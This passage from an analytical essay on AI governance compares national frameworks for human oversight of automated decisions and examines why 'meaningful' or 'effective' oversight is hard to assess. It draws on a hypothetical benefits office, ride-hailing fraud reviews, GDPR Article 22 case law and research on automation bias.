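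To choose an arrangement, an organisation rates the probability and severity of harm to the people a decision affects, each as high or low. In the framework's example, an online shop that recommends products can leave humans out of the loop because harm is unlikely and minor. Under the framework, organisations should also consider whether a harm is reversible and whether human involvement is feasible.

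The shop is an easy case. Suppose, however, that the benefits system wrongly refuses 2% of 50,000 claims a year. The harm to each claimant is severe, but its probability is open to dispute. An agency could call 2% low, while a disability charity could point to the 1,000 people wrongly refused. The matrix has no threshold between low and high, and it does not assign a particular oversight arrangement to every combination of severity and probability. But the agency has to write down its reasons, which gives the charity something specific to dispute.

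In January 2026 Singapore published a further framework for AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. Because approving every step would defeat the purpose of using an agent, the framework asks organisations to define checkpoints at which a person must approve an action, particularly if it is high-stakes or irreversible. It also asks them to audit regularly whether this oversight still works, partly because of automation bias.

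Asking for audits of the oversight itself improves on the matrix, but the organisation chooses the checkpoints and decides what counts as effective oversight. Both frameworks are voluntary, as is AI Verify, Singapore's testing scheme.

### Australia and China: general statements of control

Australia's eight AI Ethics Principles, published in November 2019, include human oversight under accountability rather than as a separate principle. Those responsible for a system should be identifiable, and people should "enable" human oversight. The principles do not specify what the overseer should be able to do. Under the contestability principle, people significantly affected by a system should have a timely way to challenge its use or results. This might matter more to a benefits claimant than the oversight clause.

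Later Australian guidance is more practical. Under a voluntary safety standard of September 2024, organisations should enable human control or intervention to achieve "meaningful human oversight". In October 2025 the National AI Centre condensed that advice into six practices, the last being to maintain human control. The government had also proposed making similar rules mandatory for high-risk uses, but in its National AI Plan of December 2025 it relied on existing laws instead. Australia has no general law requiring human oversight of AI, though an organisation that ignores the guidance may still break privacy or discrimination law.

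China's Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence, which a government expert committee issued in September 2021, use much stronger language. Under these norms, humans should have full power to make their own decisions and to choose whether to accept an AI service. They should also be able to withdraw from an interaction with an AI system or terminate its operation at any time, so that AI always remains under human control.

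It is unclear which humans the norms mean. It makes sense for a claimant to refuse to deal with the benefits system and for an official to switch it off, but a claimant presumably should not be able to switch it off for everybody else. Because the norms do not assign these powers to particular people, an agency could tell an assessor that "humans" have all of them when the claimant has none.

The norms contain no inspection scheme. Separate Chinese rules on research ethics, in force on a trial basis since December 2023, require a second review by outside experts for some projects, including highly autonomous decision systems that pose risks to safety or health. These experts review a project's ethics, mostly before anyone uses the system, so they usually have not seen how, for example, a tired doctor uses it in a hospital.

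### Canada: a human decision above a certain impact level

Canada instead wrote a binding rule for its own government, the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. Since April 2019, the Directive has applied to federal departments that use automated systems to make administrative decisions or to support the officials who make them. The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that oversees government administration, issued the Directive and has amended it several times.

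Before using a system, a department fills in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The answers place the system at one of four levels, from Level I, where the impact on people's rights, health or economic interests is small, brief and reversible, to Level IV, where it is very high and irreversible. At Levels I and II, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, people must intervene at specific points in the process, and a human must make the final decision.

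The table compares the seven approaches. For Singapore it covers the general framework of 2020, and for Australia the principles and later guidance together.

| Text | Who oversees | When | With what power | At what risk | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | "AI actors" | Not specified | Override, repair, decommission | "As appropriate" | A committee, on countries' progress |
| UNESCO | Individuals and the public | Before grave decisions, or on request | Final decision, correction | Irreversible or life-and-death effects | Nobody assigned to inspect systems |
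| Council of Europe | Left to states | Left to states | Left to states | "Significant" impact on rights | Each state's own mechanism |
| Singapore | Whoever the organisation assigns | Each decision, when needed, or never | Approve, take over, or none | The organisation's own rating | No outside check required |
| Australia | People responsible for the system | Not fixed | Control or intervention | No fixed threshold | No outside check required |
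| China | "Humans" | At any time | Refuse, withdraw, terminate | All systems | Expert review of some projects |
| Canada | A human decision-maker | Before the final decision | Final decision | Levels III and IV | Published assessment and peer review |

Canada gives the clearest guidance on human oversight, partly because its Treasury Board has an easier task than UNESCO. The Board can give orders to departments about a fairly narrow class of decisions, while UNESCO has to find wording that suits nearly every country and every use of AI.

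### Auditing the Canadian rule

Suppose a Canadian department uses the benefits system at Level III to decide 20,000 claims a year. An auditor could confirm the level from the published impact assessment, test whether the software can send a refusal before an official signs it, and search the records for unsigned decisions. If 300 refusals went out unsigned, the department broke the rule, and a second auditor with the same records would almost certainly agree.

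Even if every decision has a signature, one official may read the medical evidence and spend twenty minutes on each claim while another signs sixty refusals an hour. Both pass, because a human formally made the final decision. The auditor could see the difference in the time stamps, but the Directive sets no minimum time and no share of errors that an official must catch. The auditor could raise concerns about the second official but not cite a numerical requirement that the department had failed to meet.

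Other requirements in the Directive might improve the review. Departments must train staff in how a system works, with stricter demands at higher levels, and outside experts must review the system before use from Level II upwards. An auditor can check that officials completed the training and that the experts delivered their report, but these checks do not show how carefully an official reads each claim under a heavy caseload.

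The impact level also deserves scrutiny, because the department itself answers the questionnaire that determines it. The questions cover both the system's impact and the steps the department has taken to reduce its risks. If the department scores at least 80% of the available points for those steps, it gets a 15% deduction from its impact score. Level III begins just above 50%, so with the deduction, a system with a raw score of 55% would drop to Level II, where no human has to make the final decision. Good consultation and data checks may well make a system safer, but it's odd that they can remove the requirement for a human decision.

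One defence of the Canadian approach is that courts can also review administrative decisions, so the Directive is not the only safeguard. Under Canadian law, an official who has the discretion to decide a claim may not simply follow someone else's rule without considering the case. A judge could therefore find that an official who signs sixty refusals an hour never really decided them. None of the voluntary frameworks provides this independent check on quality. But it depends on a claimant who suspects what happened, has the time and money to challenge it, and can obtain the time stamps showing how quickly the official signed.

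## Why these statements give no test of compliance

Canada's Directive at least lets an auditor search the records for unsigned decisions. Most ethics guidelines on human oversight give an assessor less than that. Since 2019, several critics have argued that better wording alone would not solve this problem, because it also comes from the lack of institutions around the guidelines. Applied to human oversight, the argument has four steps:

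1. An assessor can find a requirement met or unmet only if the four parts of a criterion are fixed: what to examine, what level suffices, what evidence counts and who judges.
2. The guidelines fix none of these for human oversight.
3. Interpretation cannot fill the gap, because oversight serves several aims and these call for different arrangements.
4. An organisation can therefore present almost any arrangement as compliant.

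No single critic makes the whole argument, and most of the critics were writing about AI ethics in general. Each step also faces a serious objection, and the argument needs some revisions before it is sound.

### Two assessors in a benefits office

In a hypothetical local benefits office, a system recommends refusing 200 claims a month. One caseworker has four minutes to check each recommendation before the letters go out, and can reverse any of them. Last month the caseworker reversed four. The office announces that it follows the 2019 European guidelines, and two assessors come to check.

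The first assessor finds the office compliant because a person sees every refusal before it takes effect, can change it, and sometimes does. The office therefore has a human in the loop. It also fits an example from the European Commission's 2020 White Paper, recounted in *Proceduralizing control and discretion* (Koulu, 2020), in which a human would always make the decision to reject a social security application.

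The second assessor finds the office non-compliant. A typical file contains 15 pages of forms, payslips and letters, which nobody can read and weigh in four minutes. The guidelines call for a meaningful opportunity for human choice, and confirming 98% of recommendations at this speed hardly seems to involve such a choice.

The two assessors agree on every fact, and neither has misread the guidelines. More investigation wouldn't settle their disagreement, because the guidelines don't specify whether four minutes is enough.

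The 98% figure doesn't settle the matter either. If the system wrongly recommended refusal in four cases, the caseworker may have caught every error. If it did so in 30, the office wrongly refused at least 26 people last month. To find out, someone would have to decide a sample of the claims again, slowly and without seeing the system's recommendations.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking correction rates, the reasons for corrections and the time spent on reviews. It adds that a high correction rate is not necessarily a good sign, so assessors should also review individual cases. It also urges caution about counting objections, since people may not object if they don't know how or fear that objecting will harm them. If only three claimants appealed last month, for example, that is weak evidence that the other refusals were right.

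### "Reasonable care" has no number either

Asking for a fixed level of oversight can seem excessive. The law requires drivers to take reasonable care, and courts regularly decide whether a driver has done so, though no number defines reasonable care. If that standard is good enough for road accidents, "appropriate oversight" might be good enough for benefits claims.

However, a judge deciding whether a driver took "reasonable care" can use earlier cases and evidence about what careful drivers do, and a higher court can correct mistakes. Together these settle how much care is required, what evidence counts and who judges, which the rule itself leaves open.

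Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, makes a similar point by comparing AI with medicine. Many AI ethics initiatives have adopted principles that closely resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt argues that principles have influenced medicine because medicine has four things that AI development lacks.

- **Common aims and duties:** Doctors and patients both broadly want the patient to be healthy, and doctors have a duty to put the patient's interests first. AI companies and their employees owe their main duty of this kind to shareholders.
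- **Professional history and norms:** Medicine has developed detailed standards over centuries, often after terrible failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, for example, followed Nazi experiments on people. Software engineering has no well-defined standard of care.
- **Proven methods for applying principles:** Doctors rarely reason directly from principles. They rely more on hospital policies and earlier cases, while ethics committees and professional boards deal with difficult ones.
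- **Accountability:** A negligent doctor can face a lawsuit or lose the licence to practise. A computing association can do little more than expel a member, who can usually carry on working.

This explains well why an open standard can work in a hospital and fail in a software company. But Mittelstadt is writing about the people who develop AI, and overseers often belong to other professions. A radiologist who oversees a diagnostic system is still a doctor, so an assessor can ask what a competent radiologist would have done with the same scan. The benefits caseworker has some guidance, because administrative law covers in detail how officials should decide claims, but it probably offers much less on how long they should spend on a system's recommendation. Someone who checks a social media filter has even less tradition to draw on.

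Yeung, Howes and Pogrebna (2019), in *AI Governance by Human Rights-Centred Design, Deliberation and Oversight*, show that human rights law also uses open wording. The European Convention on Human Rights allows states to restrict free expression where this is "necessary in a democratic society", a phrase about as vague as those in AI ethics. Courts have clarified such phrases by ruling on many particular cases. Yeung and colleagues therefore want human rights to be the standard for AI, with regular testing, records that can serve as evidence, and an independent regulator that can investigate and punish. Their proposal would settle who judges and what evidence is available, but it would leave the required level of oversight mostly to case-by-case decisions, so the benefits office might wait years for a ruling on anything like its four-minute reviews.

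So a guideline does not have to contain all four parts of a criterion itself, but some institution has to supply the missing ones. As Yeung and colleagues point out, the 2019 guidelines make no provision for independent oversight or enforcement. No court or regulator has the job of deciding whether the benefits office follows them, so no body of rulings on them can build up.

### Leaving the details for later

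A defender of the guidelines could reply that general principles are a starting point, to which others should add the details for each sector. Mittelstadt accepts that, at best, vague concepts let people work out requirements that suit the context. Klöver and Fanta, whose article *No red lines* is generally critical, still find the guidelines "remarkably concrete" compared with earlier voluntary codes.

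The guidelines give an assessor something to look for. Under the definition of human-in-the-loop, for example, an assessor would look at whether a person can intervene in every decision cycle. But the guidelines do not specify what level of oversight is enough, what evidence would show it, or who judges.

It is also only partly clear what an assessor should examine. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), several people may share oversight. An operator might monitor individual outputs, an expert might review borderline cases, and developers might analyse the system's behaviour over time. The benefits office could tell the second assessor that its caseworker is only one part of its oversight, and that the vendor's engineers look for patterns of error. Whether this is a good answer depends on whether the assessor should examine the caseworker or the whole arrangement.

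The defender's reply also assumes that whoever adds the details later can rely on the agreement behind the principle, which Mittelstadt denies. Every step from a principle to a practical rule involves a new choice that needs its own justification. Everyone involved with the benefits office may agree that people should oversee refusals. The manager then chooses four minutes per case because that is what the staff budget allows. The expert group's agreement on human oversight does not justify this number, although the manager can cite the guidelines when asked about it.

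This matters more because the people who fill in the details can have a stake in the result. Mittelstadt objects that developers have to interpret principles as they see fit, often in companies where ethical considerations compete with cost and speed. The benefits office has a similar incentive, since every extra minute per case adds more than three hours of staff time a month.

### Several aims and 13 hours

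An assessor could perhaps work out the right level of oversight from its purpose, which is a common way to interpret a vague rule. If oversight had a single purpose, this would work fairly well, and the assessor would ask whether the office's arrangement achieves it.

Koulu, a legal scholar at the University of Helsinki, examines what human decision-makers contribute to legal decisions. They have discretion, so they can use common sense and depart from the usual approach in exceptional circumstances. They can also make people feel heard. Koulu cites procedural justice research suggesting that feeling heard depends on being able to speak one's mind, not necessarily on getting written reasons. The law also makes the human decision-maker responsible for the result.

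In the benefits office, different aims would lead to very different uses of the caseworker's 13 hours.

- **Catching errors:** The caseworker could skip the 140 clearest refusals and spend 13 minutes on each of the other 60. This would probably catch more errors if most of them are in the doubtful cases, but 140 people would receive a refusal that no human had looked at.
- **Respecting dignity:** The caseworker could phone claimants before refusing them. With 15 minutes per call, there would be time for about 53 of the 200, and many of the calls might not change the decision.
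- **Assigning responsibility:** The caseworker could sign all 200 decisions, so that every claimant knows who made theirs. Four minutes is plenty of time for that.

The two assessors may have had different aims. The office's arrangement looks fine for assigning responsibility but poor for catching errors. Even assigning responsibility this way has a problem, which Koulu describes using Elish's term "moral crumple zone": a person who had little control over an automated system gets the blame when it fails. Here that person would be the caseworker, whose name will be on all 26 wrongful refusals if a newspaper discovers them.

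Later texts do not settle which aim comes first. *Better together* notes that the 2019 guidelines connect human oversight with autonomy, whereas the EU's AI Act puts a different purpose first and does not explicitly give autonomy as an aim. Scholars also disagree on whether the caseworker is an overseer. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines an overseer as someone who can intervene but is not a necessary link in the normal chain of decisions. The caseworker does not fit this definition, because no refusal goes out without the caseworker's confirmation. On this view, someone who monitors the system and can really intervene might provide better oversight than someone who approves each case with little scrutiny.

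One objection is that these conflicts are less serious in practice than in the abstract, because people who work in a particular setting often know which aim matters most there. Any fixed threshold would also ignore context. Four minutes is more than enough for a claimant who lives outside the district, but forty may be too few for a disputed medical history, so a general minimum of ten minutes would waste time on the first claim and be too short for the second.

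This is a good argument against one threshold for every case, but the office could still set its own thresholds. It could decide that residence checks need two minutes and medical disputes an hour, and that no more than two refusals in a hundred may be wrong. An assessor could then check whether the office meets them. The context helps to justify these thresholds, but someone still has to choose them and decide which aim has priority.

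The guidelines do not specify that choice, so a neighbouring office with identical claims could put dignity first, and the guidelines would provide no basis for calling either office wrong. Yeung and colleagues make a similar complaint about conflicts between ethical values in general. Under the guidelines, organisations should reason about such trade-offs and document them, but there is no substantive guidance on how to do so.

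Agreement on a word can hide this problem for a long time. *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Stix, 2021) gives the example of safety, which appears with security in over 81% of the documents that Fjeld and colleagues surveyed. People still have different thresholds for what counts as safe, so drafters can agree on a text that causes difficulties once someone has to apply it.

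### Who benefits from the gap

The benefits office could go further and let its system send refusals automatically, and still present itself as compliant. Management decided to use the system and can withdraw it, which fits human-in-command, and an analyst looks at the refusal rate every month, which fits the monitoring part of human-on-the-loop. Data protection law might well forbid this arrangement, and critics could say that the risk calls for closer oversight, but the office could still cite a definition in the guidelines. Only a system that nobody chose, monitors or can stop would clearly fail, and few organisations have such a system.

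Yeung and colleagues call AI ethics an "empty vessel" because anyone can decide what it contains. They doubt that technology companies will decide well, because being first to market can be extremely profitable. They acknowledge that self-regulation has worked in a few industries. American nuclear power companies regulated themselves effectively after the Three Mile Island accident, when they belonged to what researchers call a "community of shared fate", in which an accident at one company could hurt them all. Benefits offices don't have this motive, since one office's wrongful refusals mostly hurt its own claimants.

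Thomas Metzinger, the philosopher in the expert group who called trustworthy AI conceptual nonsense, made a harsher accusation. In slides for a panel three weeks before the group presented its final text, Metzinger (2019) defined "ethics washing" as organising and cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. He counted 23 members from companies and only four philosophers among the group's 52 experts. In an op-ed that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpted, he later called the final text "deliberately vague", but also the best in the world on its subject.

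Klöver and Fanta give the most detailed account of how this happened. Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, had to define "red lines", or uses of AI that Europe should rule out. Their list included scoring citizens and automatically identifying people by their faces. Industry representatives pushed to remove the term "red lines", and the final text contains neither it nor "non-negotiable". Haggstrom (2019) shares Metzinger's disappointment in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, but he had also worked with Metzinger on passages that the group did not use.

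This is decent evidence that industry weakened the guidelines, though it comes largely from people who lost the argument. It is much weaker evidence about human oversight, because none of the reported red lines set a standard for overseers. A group of 52 people with different interests might have written a vague paragraph without anyone intending to. Mittelstadt expects such vagueness whenever many different parties look for common values.

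The fear that ethics would replace regulation also proved wrong in the EU. Stix points out that the Commission used the group's seven requirements as the basis for its first proposals for legal duties on high-risk systems. It is harder to rule out that the work on ethics delayed regulation. According to Klöver and Fanta, the group interrupted its discussion of laws in November 2018 because it feared that the guidelines would not be ready in time. For the assessors in the benefits office, however, a vague paragraph is just as hard to apply whatever its writers intended.

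### The easy test, and the risk of box-ticking

Human oversight does have a very easy test, since computer records can show that a person was in the loop and pressed the button. The benefits office would pass it with 200 log entries a month. Oversight appeals to lawmakers because they can add it to existing procedures and verify it afterwards. Koulu fears that it could become an "empty procedural shell" that justifies automation without protecting anyone's rights. This criticism is in some ways more worrying than the claim that oversight has no test.

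Koulu's companion article, *Human Control over Automation* (2020), calls the policy focus on human control "insufficient and misguided". Research on how people work with machines has long shown that people often supervise automation poorly, and Koulu finds that EU policy documents do not reflect this. Koulu also warns that fundamental criticism of human oversight will become harder once the law has built rights and duties around it.

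More precise guidelines might only produce more box-ticking, because a caseworker can pass a precise check without exercising any judgment. If a guideline required 15 minutes per case, the caseworker could leave a file open for 15 minutes without reading it. If it required the caseworker to reverse 5% of recommendations, the caseworker could choose them at random. The expert group itself insisted that its assessment list was meant to prompt ethical reflection, not box-ticking.

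The evidence Mittelstadt cites suggests that vagueness does little to prevent this. People often follow codes of ethics to the letter or treat them as checklists. One study found that the code of the ACM, a large computing association, had little effect on the everyday decisions of software engineers and students. Mittelstadt describes that code as short, theoretical and lacking in specific norms. A meta-analysis of codes at work found that merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes had an effect only where organisations actively enforced them and made them part of their culture. The digital rights organisation Access Now replies to the expert group in *Algorithmic accountability* that open reflection has its place, but only after the boxes have been ticked.

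The choice of criteria also matters. A caseworker can easily accumulate review time and reversals without thinking about any claim. Good results on test claims with known errors would be much harder to fake, as long as the caseworker could not tell which claims were tests. Such tests still would not show whether claimants felt heard, so the assessor would also have to read some files and talk to people. The box-ticking objection therefore seems right about bad criteria. A certificate for 15-minute reviews could be worse than no certificate, because it might stop people from asking what the caseworker does in that time.

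### Making principles actionable

Stix proposes keeping ethical principles but improving how groups develop them. The paper makes three recommendations for developing "actionable" principles, meaning ones that governments can put into practice in policy. It uses the 2019 guidelines as a case study, and Stix coordinated the expert group while writing it (footnote 1).

- **A landscape assessment:** Before drafting, a group should study the technology, existing laws and public concerns. Critics partly blamed the weak recommendations of a New York City task force on automated decisions on its lack of resources for such a study.
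- **Wide participation:** A group should consult people from many sectors before, during and after drafting. The expert group did better than most here. Its pilot of the assessment list, for example, included 50 day-long interviews with selected companies.
- **Mechanisms for implementation:** The principles should come with tools such as testing protocols and audit trails, and with guidance on who should use them.

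All of this would help with human oversight. A landscape assessment would presumably have turned up the research on poor supervision that Koulu finds missing. Consultation could show whether benefits claimants would rather have a phone call or a more careful check of their file, and an audit trail would give an assessor evidence.

But a principle can be actionable in Stix's sense without being assessable. The 2019 guidelines did well by Stix's standard, since they shaped the EU's plans for legislation, yet the two assessors in the benefits office would still disagree. Stix proposes ways to develop principles but deliberately leaves open what they should contain, including the level of performance an overseer must reach.

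### The version that survives

People can assess oversight without a number in the guidelines, just as courts and professions routinely assess people against open standards. Oversight is also testable in principle, since the benefits office could already set a sensible criterion for itself. The argument fails if it denies either point.

It seems that nobody can assess oversight consistently until somebody decides which aims have priority, what level is good enough, what evidence counts and who judges. A regulator, a court, a profession or the organisation itself could make these decisions. The 2019 guidelines leave most of them open and do not assign them to anyone independent, so the organisation usually makes them. An assessor can then check whether the organisation keeps to its own criterion, but the guidelines provide no way to tell whether that criterion is strict enough.

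This version is weaker where overseers belong to a strong profession, as doctors do. It can also apply to a new law until regulators and courts have interpreted it. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) reports a concern that the AI Act's oversight duty has no precedent and leaves providers much room for interpretation. But unlike the guidelines, the Act has authorities and courts that can eventually decide whether four minutes is enough.

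## What "meaningful" and "effective" oversight mean

Laws and guidelines often call for "meaningful" or "effective" human oversight. Different texts use these words for different things, although both sound stricter than "oversight" alone. A text could require that a human be present, be able to change the outcome, or improve outcomes by being involved. Anyone deciding how much oversight is enough first has to know which of these they are measuring.

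### Presence, ability and effect

Suppose a ride-hailing company uses software to detect fraud by its drivers. The software recommends closing 60 accounts a day, and a reviewer confirms or rejects each closure before it happens. Login records show that the reviewer is present. To establish the reviewer's ability, an assessor would have to find out whether rejecting a closure keeps the account open and whether the reviewer has enough time and information to judge. To establish the reviewer's effect, the assessor would have to compare the results with what would have happened without the reviewer.

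A reviewer can have the ability without improving anything. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations to close drivers' accounts for fraud are wrong. If the reviewer rejects 20 of those but also 30 correct ones, mistakes rise from 50 to 60. But only 30 honest drivers lose their accounts instead of 50, while 30 fraudsters keep theirs. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to take away an honest driver's income than to let a fraudster carry on.

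*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) uses its title to describe mentioning a "human in the loop" mainly to make a system look good. It cites a review of over a hundred studies in which combinations of humans and AI did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks. Adding a human made the results worse where the AI outperformed the humans, but the combination brought gains where it did not. Nobody should therefore infer an improvement from a human's presence. The review does not show that overseers are useless, however, because a combination can beat the AI alone without beating the better of the two.

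The ability to override a system can itself do harm. Some aircraft manufacturers let the flight system override the pilot to prevent human error, while others let the pilot override the system. Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, argues that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and therefore ignore an AI system's advice when it would help them most. He suggests that decision-makers who know this about themselves should commit in advance to following the advice, as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast. This is reasonable if the system is better at the difficult cases. It would be a bad policy at the ride-hailing company if the software mistook a new model of phone for a sign of fraud, because the reviewer would have promised not to correct the error.

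### The test in data protection law

Closing a driver's account probably has a significant enough effect to fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. The article allows exceptions, for example when a contract makes the automated decision necessary or the person has consented, but the person can ask for human intervention afterwards. The article does not apply if a human is meaningfully involved before the decision.

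This gives the company a reason to claim that its reviewer is meaningfully involved. European data protection authorities anticipated the problem in their joint guidelines on Article 22. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), a tool for Dutch organisations, quotes the guidelines, under which a company cannot escape the article by "fabricating human involvement" and oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. These requirements mainly test whether the reviewer is able to change a decision, although someone who has the authority and never thinks about using it would also fail. The guidelines do not require the reviewer's involvement to improve the decisions.

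The EU Court of Justice extended the test in December 2023. A lender had refused a person a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave them a low score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the rules on automated decisions would not have given applicants an explanation of their scores, because the lender does not know how the agency calculates them and the agency would not have had to explain them.

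A human at the end of a process therefore does not guarantee that the earlier steps fall outside Article 22. The Court did not set a numerical threshold for "strongly", but relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. A bank that refuses 70% of low-scoring applicants would be harder to classify, particularly if its staff had independent reasons for many of those refusals.

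The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had looked more closely at the human reviewers in April 2023. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and argued that its staff had made the decisions. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court disagreed because Uber had not shown that the staff's involvement was much more than symbolic. Among other things, Uber had not explained their qualifications and level of knowledge. In a parallel case, the court ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to explain how it used drivers' automatically generated earnings profiles and fraud scores.

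In the Uber case, the company had to produce the evidence, and an independent judge decided whether it was good enough. The 2019 guidelines lack these two parts of an assessment criterion. But the court did not specify how much a reviewer must know or how long a review must take. Companies have good reason to care about these details, since *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) connects an €825 million fine against Uber with Article 22.

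Article 22 had not changed by late October 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package described in Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026). The proposal would have let companies use the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. An early compromise text in the Council appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but still had to negotiate with the European Parliament.

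### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Courts can decide that a particular reviewer was only symbolic, but an organisation setting up a review needs to know what a reviewer must have. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), who come from psychology, law, philosophy and computer science, give the most systematic answer in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold. Removing the conditions one at a time from the case of the ride-hailing reviewer shows what each contributes.

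- **Causal power:** The overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Without it, the reviewer rejects a closure and the software closes the account anyway.
- **Epistemic access:** The overseer knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and what would reduce it. Without it, the reviewer sees a fraud score of 93 but none of the trips behind it. The reviewer can save any driver's account but has no way to tell which drivers deserve it.
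- **Self-control:** The overseer can decide on any available course of action and carry it out. Without it, the reviewer has the right button and all the trip records, but is in the tenth hour of a night shift and can no longer concentrate. A job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders has the same effect.
- **Fitting intentions:** The overseer intends to reduce risks, with due regard for the people affected. Without them, a well-informed and wide-awake reviewer who earns a bonus for every closed account has little reason to look for mistakes.

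Causal power can be missing even when the software works. The EDPS describes a Polish system that, between 2014 and 2019, sorted job seekers into three groups to decide how much support they got. Job centre advisers had the authority to change the classification, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. An assessor who tested the software would have found a working override, but would have had to talk to the advisers to learn that some of them could not use it.

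The EDPS gives Robodebt as an example of unfitting intentions. This Australian scheme compared tax records with the income people had reported to the benefits agency. Between 2016 and 2019 it sent debt notices that many employees processed without proper review, because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy. The EDPS concludes that the employees could in theory have overridden the notices, but their intentions did not fit the role. This seems a little harsh, since management set the targets. The scheme also averaged people's annual income evenly across the year, which created false debts for those with irregular work. A conscientious employee could have stopped individual notices but could not have corrected this method.

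It is not always clear which condition has failed. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was reportedly watching a television show on her phone. She may have lacked fitting intentions, or the job may have been too monotonous for anyone to stay attentive. Sterz and colleagues see the same ambiguity in automation bias. When a system works well for a long time, people learn to be careless, which could count as a problem of self-control or of intentions. The remedy depends on which condition failed, because better incentives don't help much if nobody could do the job attentively for eight hours.

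Sterz and colleagues think moral responsibility also requires the first three conditions, so they summarise effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. This gives a reason not to blame the benefits caseworker who signed 200 refusals at four minutes each. The caseworker could not learn enough about the claims, and so was not fully responsible for the errors. The conditions can also affect one another. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment with a simulated drone crash, in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash.

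Sterz and colleagues list 16 factors that can help or hinder an overseer. Time pressure mostly reduces epistemic access, but in extreme cases it also removes causal power, because nobody can press a button that is available for only a split second. Accountability can help or hinder. A reviewer who has to justify decisions may read the files more carefully, but one who has to write a report only after rejecting a recommendation may find it easier to accept them all. Role conflict is another factor, since a hiring manager who must both find the best candidates and correct unfairness may neglect one task for the other.

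These factors are useful to anyone designing a review, but the four conditions are not yet an assessment criterion. The definitions include the words "sufficient" and "fitting", which Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave vague because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of oversight. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, so calling someone "effective" means effective enough for the setting, but they don't specify how much is enough. An assessor could use the conditions to find out what is missing but would have to get the required level from somewhere else.

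The result of an assessment may also become outdated. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) points out that people keep the competence they need for oversight through practice, and that AI systems now do much of the work that provided it. The ride-hailing reviewer might have spent five years investigating fraud before the company bought the software. A successor who has only ever confirmed the software's recommendations could have the same access to the records but understand much less of them.

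### The same words with different meanings

Sterz and colleagues treat "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms. The EDPS, which builds on their conditions, defines the two words separately. It calls oversight meaningful if it is active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions, rather than a formality. It calls oversight effective if it tangibly improves outcomes, in particular by preventing or reducing harm, promoting fairness and making decisions better and more reliable.

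Both definitions concern effect, which makes them hard to tell apart. They also differ from the test in data protection law. The reviewer who raised the number of mistakes from 50 to 60 might well be "meaningfully" involved under Article 22, because they read every file and used real authority, but might not be under the EDPS definition. A company that advertises "meaningful human oversight" could therefore be claiming to meet either of two different standards.

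Read literally, the EDPS definition makes effectiveness depend on whether there was a problem to catch, because it defines oversight by its effect. A lifeguard who watches attentively on a day when nobody gets into trouble has no tangible effect on the number of drownings, and so would not count as effective that day. Under the four conditions, the lifeguard is effective, because they could and would have rescued someone. The EDPS definition works better over a longer period, or when an assessor deliberately introduces errors and counts how many the overseer catches.

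When the EDPS summarises the four conditions, it also replaces self-control with agency, which it explains as being able to override a decision when appropriate. This overlaps with causal power and does not cover reviewer exhaustion. The EDPS does ask organisations elsewhere for healthy working hours and enough time, but someone who used only its list could forget to check whether overseers are too tired to do the job.

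### When a recommendation becomes the decision

An overseer can meet a formal requirement while the system in effect decides. In 2019, the researcher Ben Wagner called this "quasi-automation", in which humans serve as a rubber stamp in an otherwise automated process. His examples included border searches based on passenger records and the moderation of social media posts. Wagner worried that rules for automated decisions may not apply once a human has signed, which would leave a legal gap. The guidelines on Article 22 formally close this gap by not counting a rubber stamp as human involvement, but someone still has to find out what the human did.

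The EDPS uses the term more broadly, for human decisions that a system's recommendations influence. It gives the example of a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. The rating helped determine whether a suspect could join a rehabilitation programme called Checkpoint instead of facing charges. Officers made the final decision but often followed the tool, which the EDPS calls a classic case of automation bias.

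Frequent agreement with the tool is weak evidence of automation bias, as it was with the benefits caseworker. The police could learn more by having officers record their own rating before they see the tool's. If an officer first rates 30 suspects differently from the tool and then adopts its rating for 20 of them, the tool has influenced those decisions. That could be good if the tool was right about those 20. To show automation bias, the police would also need to know how often officers gave up a correct rating for a wrong one.

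Sterz and colleagues mention this order of work as a way to protect independent judgment, because a high risk score can draw attention to the facts that support it. The EDPS recommends more generally that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system decides by itself and provide oversight accordingly. For Durham, this might have meant having someone other than the officer on duty review the decisions.

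### A necessary step or a possible correction

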